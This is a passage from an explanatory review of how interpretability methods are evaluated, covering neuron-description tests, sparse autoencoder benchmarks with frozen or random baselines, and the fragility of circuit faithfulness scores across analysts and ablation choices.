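where *w* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The score ranges from −1 to 1. It is high if heads are close to their own group and far from the others. These are the averages for the five circuits on which they tried it:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Simpler system |
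|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored much higher than random ones. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the published analysis. The exception was the circuit in Pythia-160M, the model with the doubtful "previous-token" head.

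However, the silhouette score measures only the grouping. If an agent sorted the heads perfectly and then wrote a false description for every group, its score would not change. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and say that it doesn't solve all the problems they found. An agent's developer can use the score to find the most coherent of several groupings, but someone still has to test the descriptions.

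### Goodfire's claim about neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's project to describe the neurons of GPT-2, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* for the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition and could understand most neurons directly. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and concluded that its neurons are interpretable units of computation.

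Part of Tigges and colleagues' case is that the model depends on few neurons at a time. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single role, or one that matters far more than the rest. The remaining evidence comes from three tests of neuron descriptions written by agents. In the first, a language model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. In the second, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. The third showed that the agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

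The 95% result is the weakest of these, because random text rarely reveals that a description is too broad. The 73% result is much better evidence than a detection or fuzzing score, because the description has to be accurate enough to replace the neuron while the model runs. The test that involves writing new text is also hard to pass by accident, but it wouldn't reveal a second role that the description left out.

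Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, partly support the claim. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that Goodfire's figures on sparsity all come from one model. In tests of 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the increase in error, the share of neurons a model needed for each token generally fell as models grew, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so explaining one of its predictions would mean reading far more descriptions.

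A different objection is that the choice of dataset decides the result. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous researcher testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used. The researcher suggests trying random patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, strings known to make models malfunction, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. The researcher also proposes that an explanation should have to help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would.

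The post reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that the descriptions would fail on such text. But Bolukbasi and colleagues saw a neuron's apparent meaning change from song titles to historical dates when they changed the dataset. OpenAI also warned in 2023 that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unusual text. Jailbreaks make up a tiny part of any ordinary text collection, so a description could be wrong about every one of them and still be right 95% of the time.

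## Do sparse autoencoder benchmarks show that real features were found?

A description score applies to a single latent. To compare whole SAEs, researchers average these scores and also measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations, how closely its latents match known concepts, and whether changing latents changes the model's answers. Doing well on all of these measures doesn't show that an SAE has found features the model uses, because SAEs with random parts can do nearly as well as fully trained ones. On some of the measures, so can SAEs trained on models that have learned nothing.

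### What SAE training optimises

An SAE's encoder turns a model's activations *h* into latents *z*. Its decoder multiplies each latent's direction *dᵢ* by the latent's activity and adds up the results to get the reconstruction *ĥ* = Σ *zᵢdᵢ* (plus a constant). In the original design, training minimises reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ · Σ|*zᵢ*|. Newer designs often limit the number of active latents instead of penalising them. TopK keeps the *k* largest latents for every input. BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* over a batch, so some inputs can have more than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

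An SAE can do well on this objective with latents that don't match the model's features. Suppose a model represents "red" and "square" by two perpendicular directions, and a red square has an activation of 1 along each. An SAE with one latent for "red" and one for "square" reconstructs the red square perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single latent for "red square", pointing halfway between the two directions, also reconstructs it perfectly, but the penalty is only √2 · λ, about 1.41λ. Training will therefore favour the combined latent, although the model has no such feature.

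The usual measure of reconstruction is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. This is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average. It is the first term of the training objective in another form, so a high value shows mainly that the training worked. Using it as evidence of real features invites Goodhart's law, because training selects whatever dictionary reconstructs well, for whatever reason.

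### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. They trained four SAE designs on these activations and gave each the correct number of total and active latents, which nobody knows for a real model. For each feature, they looked for the latent with the most similar direction, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

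In the simpler version, all the features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. In the more realistic version, the rarest features were active in about 3 samples in a million and the most common in about 6 in 100. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%.

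Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it allows exactly 20 active latents for every input. The other designs control the number more loosely, which allows more solutions that reconstruct well with the wrong latents. Even TopK missed most of the rare features in the realistic version. Leaving out a feature that is almost never active barely raises an SAE's average error.

The low percentages matter less to someone who mainly wants to account for a model's ordinary activity. With the feature frequencies in this experiment, the most common 9% of features make up about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% make up nearly 99%. But the low percentages are a serious problem for someone looking for a feature that is active only in rare, dangerous situations.

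Real features are probably not random or independent, and nobody knows whether a real network has 32 features for every dimension. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. These are the results with 20 active latents:

| Design | Variance explained | Average similarity of features to their closest latents |
|---|---|---|
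| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

The designs rank in the same order in both columns, so on this dataset better reconstruction went with better feature recovery. But reconstruction was a poor measure of how well any design recovered the features. Matryoshka explained 77% of the variance, even though its latents pointed in largely different directions from the features.

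### SAEs with random parts

For a real model there are no known features to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues used a null test. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and prevented some parts from learning:

- In the Frozen Decoder, each latent keeps the random direction it started with, and only the encoder learns. This tests whether a good score requires learned directions.
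- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. Korznikov and colleagues had noticed that reconstruction stopped improving much early in training, when most directions were still close to where they began. They wanted to know whether small adjustments were enough.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the weights that decide which inputs activate a latent stay random. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder. This tests whether a good score requires learned patterns of activity.

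They then compared the SAEs on standard scores. The interpretability score is a detection score for the latents' descriptions. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that uses only one latent to predict, for example, a text's topic. To test editing, they took a sentence such as "Paris is in France" and replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a successful edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

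The headline results put the best frozen SAE close to the trained one, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the same frozen SAE was not the best on every score. These are the figures for BatchTopK:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
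| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, and the Frozen Decoder scored only slightly higher. In a later layer of Gemma, even the fully trained SAE scored just 0.512, which helps explain why the frozen ones matched it there.

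The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. Its minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. In the 2,304 dimensions of this layer, a real feature will be almost perpendicular to a random starting direction, and within this limit a latent can turn towards the feature until their similarity is about 0.6 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Without any turning, even the closest of 73,728 random directions would usually have a similarity to the feature of only about 0.1. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, editing still scored 0.681, compared with roughly 0.55 when the directions couldn't move. The small learned part of each direction therefore seems to account for much of the editing performance.

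The Frozen Decoder did well on probing for a different reason, which is that probing uses only the encoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled a trained SAE's decoder so that each latent got another latent's direction. The scores for probing and descriptions stayed the same, because descriptions also use only the encoder. Neither score can show whether a latent's direction is right. Korznikov and colleagues add that, with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

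Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE three times, on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of variance explained and in 41 of 60 on probing and editing. The frozen SAEs therefore came close to the trained ones but did not "match" them, as the abstract says they did. Even so, an SAE whose directions are mostly random should not come this close on a score meant to show that it has found the model's features.

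### SAEs trained on random language models

Korznikov and colleagues kept a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, at each size, compared the trained model with versions that had random weights. In one version, they kept the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model) and randomised everything else.

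In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the latents' descriptions were about the same whether the weights were trained or random. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in small models. An earlier Anthropic study also found that description scores clearly separated trained from random models, but it used single-layer models.

Descriptions of a random model's latents can score well because they can be true. The model's input is still real text, and the word "Tuesday" is converted to the same initial numbers each time it appears. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that is active on "Tuesday", and a language model can describe that latent correctly. When Heap and colleagues ran a control that gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers, so that no latent could reliably follow it, description scores fell almost to chance.

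They also found a measure that does separate trained from random models. For each latent, they calculated how its total activity was divided among different tokens and took the entropy:

*H* = − Σ *pₜ* log₂ *pₜ*

where *pₜ* is the share of activity on token *t*. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests that later latents depended less on particular words. In the random models it did not, and it was generally lower. Heap and colleagues call entropy an indirect measure of how abstract a latent is. It can't serve as a score for quality, because their control, whose latents followed nothing at all, had high entropy in every layer.

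### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

Researchers who design new SAEs mostly compare them using SAEBench, a public collection of tests. Chanin examined six of its scores in May 2026. One is for descriptions, one is for editing, and two are for versions of probing. The original version of probing uses 5 datasets, and the other, sae-probes, uses 113.

The other two involve removing latents. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), researchers train a classifier for each of several categories, such as professions. They then remove the *N* latents that one classifier depends on most and check that this harms the other classifiers less. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), they train a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors. They then remove the *N* latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.

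Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The SAE hadn't changed, so any difference between the scores had to be noise. If the scores have a standard deviation of *s*, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 2.78 × √2 × *s*, or 3.93*s*, for 95% confidence that the difference is real. The factor is this large because five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*.

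| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Original probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, *N* = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

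For TPP with 50 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

In the second test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training. With *N* = 50 or more, TPP fell during training for all four SAEs, although their reconstructions were improving. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at the standard setting of *N* = 10. Anyone choosing by these scores would have picked a less trained version of the same SAE.

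Chanin also trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in only one setting, three times each, which is closer to what researchers usually compare. Only seven of 34 scores clearly varied more with the setting than by chance between runs. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes and one measured editing. On many of the others, including TPP and SCR at their standard settings, a different SAE scored best in each of the three runs. The rankings from different scores were also almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four more varied SAEs.

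A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so in the third test Chanin used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. The test compared the benchmark scores of 35 SAEs, of five designs, with how closely their latents matched those features. Probing scores tracked true quality fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for features the SAEs could be expected to represent. But when the probes used 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 for recognising a single feature, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at its standard setting had almost no correlation with quality (−0.03). For SCR the correlation was 0.65 with *N* = 10 but −0.64 with *N* = 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse at *N* = 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and SCR at its standard setting ranked it below 11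 of the 35 trained ones.

Chanin recommends dropping TPP and SCR, and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six scores. Its reliability probably comes from its many datasets and more careful way of fitting classifiers, which other tests could copy. The third test couldn't cover editing and description scores because they need real text. The training tests used only one language model. The correlation for SCR at its standard setting varied from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the artificial features were active.

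The most stable measures in the audit were those of reconstruction. They are good for comparing how well SAEs reconstruct activations, but the SAEs were trained to do that, and Korznikov's artificial data show that reconstruction quality can reveal little about the features.

### How a field can drift

Progress on SAEs comes from many small changes, such as a new penalty or a different threshold. Researchers adopt the version that scores best on a benchmark, and the next group builds on it. Chanin points out that this works only if the benchmark ranks SAEs reliably.

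Suppose each change makes an SAE 0.01 better or 0.01 worse, with equal probability, and the benchmark's noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. Researchers test the old and new versions once each and keep the one with the higher score. They will adopt a good change about 64% of the time and a bad one about 36% of the time. After 20 rounds, the improvements they have reported will add up to about 0.24 on average, but the real improvement will be only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 if the benchmark had no noise.

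Averaging over more runs would reduce this problem, because the noise is as likely to favour one version as the other, but it wouldn't correct a biased score. If a score falls as SAEs train, researchers who select for high scores will tend to choose changes that make training less effective, and repeating the measurement will make them more confident in the choice. They may also unknowingly reject real improvements.

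### Comparing latents with human annotations

Better scores may be possible where people have already labelled the concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, June 2026) studies SAEs trained on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. It uses photographs of birds labelled with features such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

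Their first score, MATCHScore, is based on finding latents that are active on the pictures with a given label. One concept may be spread over several latents, so the method can combine up to three. It starts with the latent that fits the label best, adds others that cover the labelled pictures it missed, and stops when another latent no longer helps. The score is the average F1 over all labels.

Latents can match a label by coincidence, for instance if striped birds tend to sit on branches. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a solid or a spotted breast, and removed faulty pairs by hand. The second score, TAPAScore, is

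Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

where each Δ is the average change in whether the matched latents are active. If the latents for "spotted" switch on in 60% of the pairs and those for "solid" switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. The best possible score is 2.

Both scores were clearly lower for an untrained SAE than for trained ones, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three older measures did worse. One hardly changed, another separated trained from untrained SAEs on the everyday scenes but not on the birds, and the third was higher for the untrained SAE.

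The two new scores sometimes rank SAEs differently. For TopK SAEs on the bird pictures, MATCHScore rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, SAEs with higher matching scores did not generally have a higher TAPAScore. Klotz and colleagues recommend using both scores, along with moderate-sized dictionaries. TAPAScore is probably the better evidence because editing the pictures rules out many coincidences.

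This is an improvement, but the untrained SAE in their comparison was completely random. When Chanin tested a completely random SAE on SAEBench, all six scores were lower than for the trained one, including scores on which Korznikov's partly frozen SAEs did well. Partly frozen SAEs would be a harder test for MATCHScore and TAPAScore too. Both scores also depend on existing labels, so they can't show whether a latent with no matching label represents something real. This limits their use for finding concepts nobody thought to annotate, which is one of the main reasons for training an SAE.

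### Did the SAEs fail, or only the metrics?

Korznikov and colleagues have changed their answer to this question. In the abstract of the first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they concluded that SAEs in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised version, they conclude that the metrics are insufficient and describe their findings as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues made a similar change. They first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but later retitled it to attribute the problem to the metrics.

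The later conclusions are right for the experiments on real models. If a trained SAE and a partly random one get the same score, the score can't show whether the trained SAE found real features. Korznikov and colleagues overlook this when they discuss TopK. They infer that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact of the simple setting, because partly frozen TopK SAEs also scored close to the trained one on Gemma. That may be true, but the similar scores on Gemma aren't evidence for or against it.

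The experiments on artificial data, by contrast, compare latents directly with the true features. Three of the four designs failed, even with more help than they would ever get in practice, and all four missed most of the rare features. Chanin's SAEs had average similarities of 0.56 to 0.79, which is well short of perfect but not a failure. SAEs probably recover some of a real model's features, mainly common ones and often inexactly, but nobody can yet say how many. SAEs have also performed worse than simpler tools on some practical tasks, which counts against them regardless of the benchmarks' flaws.

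Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone who proposes a new SAE should train the three frozen versions alongside it and report the gap between them on every score, preferably over several runs. A large gap would be good evidence that the SAE had learned something that random directions can't provide. The SAE might still have learned this from the text rather than from the model, as the latent for "Tuesday" did. Researchers can check for this by training the same SAE on a model with random weights.

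## Can incompatible circuits pass the same test?

Researchers who propose a circuit claim that certain components and connections carry out a particular behaviour. This is a bolder claim than a list of possible features from an SAE. They can test it by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, which gives the circuit's faithfulness score. Circuits that share few connections can all score well, and small changes to the test can change which of them scores best.

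### The choices behind a faithfulness score

GPT-2 small completes the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers usually measure this behaviour by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. A logit is the raw score a language model gives each word before it produces probabilities. If the difference is 4 for the full model and 3 when only the circuit works normally, the circuit recovers 75% of the difference.

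Kevin Wang and colleagues, who described the circuit for this task, reported a score of 87%. Joseph Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much that number depends on the details of the test. (Joseph Miller is not the Tim Miller who surveyed social science research on explanation.) They list six choices that an analyst has to make, besides choosing what to measure:

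| Choice | Options | Wang's test |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, attention heads, neurons or sparse features | Attention heads |
| What to ablate | Whole components, single connections or whole paths | Whole components |
| Replacement | Zeros, noise, activations from another prompt, or an average over many prompts | An average |
| Position | Every word in the text, or only certain words | Certain words |
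| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a run on an altered prompt | Damage a normal run |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Among seven published studies that they compared, no two had made the same choices.

The replacement activations determine what the circuit has to compute. Wang and colleagues used averages over altered prompts such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", in which no name occurs twice. The next word in these prompts is still a name, so the averages carry that information and the circuit only has to determine which name. Zeros would remove that information, so the circuit would also have to determine that a name comes next.

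When Joseph Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole components, the circuit's score rose substantially. When they did so only at the positions Wang and colleagues had specified, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. They find this worrying because that version of the test matches Wang's hypothesis best. Ablating at every position lowered the score. Some combinations of choices produced scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit rated "John" as more likely than the right name.

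Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order would have given them a much higher score. On a few prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the full model's logit difference, presumably because that difference was close to zero.

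Even when a network's program is known, which circuit counts as correct can depend on the test. Joseph Miller and colleagues studied a network that researchers had compiled from a known program to calculate what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that signal with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit under that test. It does count if the test replaces the signal with zeros, because this destroys the position. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit using zeros but searched for it with methods based on signals from other inputs, and all three methods seemed to miss parts of it. When Miller and colleagues used signals from other inputs both to define the circuit and to search for it, all three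 methods found it perfectly.

They conclude that nobody can define the best circuit for a task without specifying the test. Some of the variation in scores is harmless, because the tests measure different things. But a reader can learn very little from a score of 87% without knowing which test produced it.

### Would two analysts make the same claim?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) investigated what happens when analysts make these choices differently. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document "the general logic" of high-risk AI systems, and a circuit could help them do so. But the document is of little use if a second competent analyst, with the same model and software, would write an incompatible one.

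Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, using software released by Joseph Miller and colleagues. The settings, all taken from published implementations, included seven methods of finding a circuit, seven kinds of ablation, four measures of faithfulness and three thresholds. Mahale preregistered the study, fixing the analysis plan before running the main experiment. One circuit-finding method crashed every time, which left 15,840 preregistered combinations of settings, or specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each yielded a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a claim about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the behaviour was spread over components.

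Two specifications chosen at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, given by 41.1% of specifications, was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in the early layers. The second most common, given by 28.5%, was that it came from a few components, mainly in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a company should file a claim only if a large majority of defensible specifications support it, at least 80% even in the loosest version of the rule. If all analysts used the same measure of faithfulness, they would still disagree 59.4% of the time. Agreeing on any other single setting would reduce disagreement less, and the random seed made almost no difference.

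The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, but differences in size limited how much many pairs could overlap. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. Even if a circuit of 10 lies entirely inside a circuit of 10,000, the two share only 0.1% of all the connections in either. Based on the sizes Mahale reports, the difference in size alone rules out an overlap of more than 4% in about 47% of pairs.

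Some of the 73.2% also came from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, claims differed in 27.5% of pairs. For random circuits of the same sizes the figure was 42.3%, so the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones and do carry some information. But the 27.5% is an average over sizes, and the rate ranged from zero for circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections to between 34% and 58% at each smaller size.

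Circuits with different connections could still do the same thing, so Mahale checked whether they got the same examples right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60% of examples, hardly more than expected by chance given how often each was right (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. The evidence is weak for the smallest circuits, which were right only about half the time and so reproduced little of the behaviour. But agreement was also close to chance among the larger circuits, which were right on up to 95% of examples.

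The study covers one model and one task, and its only author also designed the program that turns circuits into claims. The choice of how to divide circuits by size made little difference, since other choices would have put the disagreement between 70% and 77%. A bigger concern is that about half of the surviving circuits come from specifications that measured comprehensiveness, because the threshold rejected almost none of those but 78% of the ones that measured sufficiency. Mahale had preregistered a repeat on another small model, Pythia-160M, but had not yet run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

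### Different connections, one mechanism

Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, published two months earlier, that circuits can look different and still implement the same mechanism. They kept the method fixed and varied the words in the prompts. Their main task was copying a sequence. After a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, the model should predict D. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture. They searched for a circuit three times under each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave them 75 circuits.

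In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different bands shared an average of 36.6% of their connections, and circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from repeating the search on new examples, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the remaining difference mattered. They added the connections found for only one band to a core shared by all five conditions. These connections improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also replaced a model's activations for one band with its activations for another.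 In all but the smallest model, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, as expected if the model represents both kinds of word in the same way.

The tests can detect real differences between circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another, and the same analysis showed that the two circuits worked differently. However, the copying circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on common words were right 71.7% of the time on rarer words, while circuits found on rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on common ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. Copying is also a very simple task, and more complicated behaviour may leave more room for different mechanisms.

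They also found that a common test for circuits would have hidden the problem. Many researchers keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. On this lenient test, the core shared by all five conditions scored 22 to 85 percentage points higher than it did with only its own connections. A circuit can therefore pass because of connections that are not in it.

The two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Mahale varied the method, including how much of the model a circuit could keep, while Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only the inputs. They report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, compared with Mahale's 60%. Their circuits were right on about 88% to 96% of examples, so two of them would agree on roughly 79% to 92% even if their mistakes were unrelated. The evidence for a single mechanism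 therefore comes from the shared core and the exchanged activations, which have no counterpart in Mahale's study.

Researchers can also mistake several mechanisms for one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that a single faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms if the dataset mixes prompts that the model handles in different ways. The number of circuits researchers find is therefore a poor guide to the number of mechanisms.

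### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits as well as to test them. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether choosing this way leads to the right circuit. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. On one set of prompts, they scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, again using KL divergence. On a second set, they counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matches the full model's answers less often.

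They started with published circuits and randomly replaced some of the parts, so that a discovery method could not be the source of any errors. On four tasks in pretrained language models, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits when the replacement activations came from other prompts. When the replacements were zeros, it misranked 53.4% of pairs on the task of continuing a sentence with a later year, no better than chance.

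Next, they compared circuits found by four automatic methods on the same tasks, again using activations from other prompts:

| Method | How it chooses connections | Pairs misranked | Average loss in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | Does the same with averaged gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | Removes connections one at a time | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
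| Edge-SP | Learns which connections to keep | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The last column shows how many percentage points worse the preferred circuit was at reproducing the model's answers. These losses are mostly small, so someone who followed the score would usually have chosen a nearly equivalent circuit. With zeros as replacements, however, the average loss for Edge-SP was almost 12 points.

Some of the misranking also occurs because two reasonable measures disagree. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit reverses these figures, and another gives "Mary" 90%. The first circuit matches the probabilities far better but gives the wrong answer. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures need not agree. But such close calls would not explain why the rate of misranking changed so much with the kind of replacement, because the circuits and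 the test of their answers stayed the same.

Geng and colleagues attribute these misrankings to ablation, which replaces the signals a circuit receives from the rest of the model with artificial ones. The circuit that works better with artificial signals may therefore score higher. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections for each pair and checked the successful ones on new prompts. In 96 pairs, at least one selection made the better circuit score higher.

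The artificial signals clearly helped cause the misranking in those pairs. But a high success rate is less surprising with up to 50 attempts at each pair. The researchers also used only pairs that were already misranked, so the 96% doesn't show how often restoring signals would spoil a correct ranking.

### The dead salmon and identifiability

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were likely to show a response by chance.

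Méloux and colleagues (2025) report a similar finding in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They gave a BERT with random weights 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance test, and a probe could also predict the sentiment to some extent. The correlations would probably disappear after a correction for multiple comparisons. The probe's success is harder to attribute to luck, because even a random network's activations can retain traces of a word like "awful".

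They then trained probes on a normal BERT and on 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences. At every layer, probes on the normal BERT did far better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what the network has learned. Training may still have taught BERT something about sentiment, since the gap between the normal BERT and the randomised copies widened in the later layers.

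Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an explanation can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Does correcting for multiple comparisons help? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or how many things the researchers tried | Only with how many things they tried |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network badly | No |
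| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | No |
| Mismatched claim | The researchers measured something other than what they claim, such as whether information is present rather than whether the network uses it | No |

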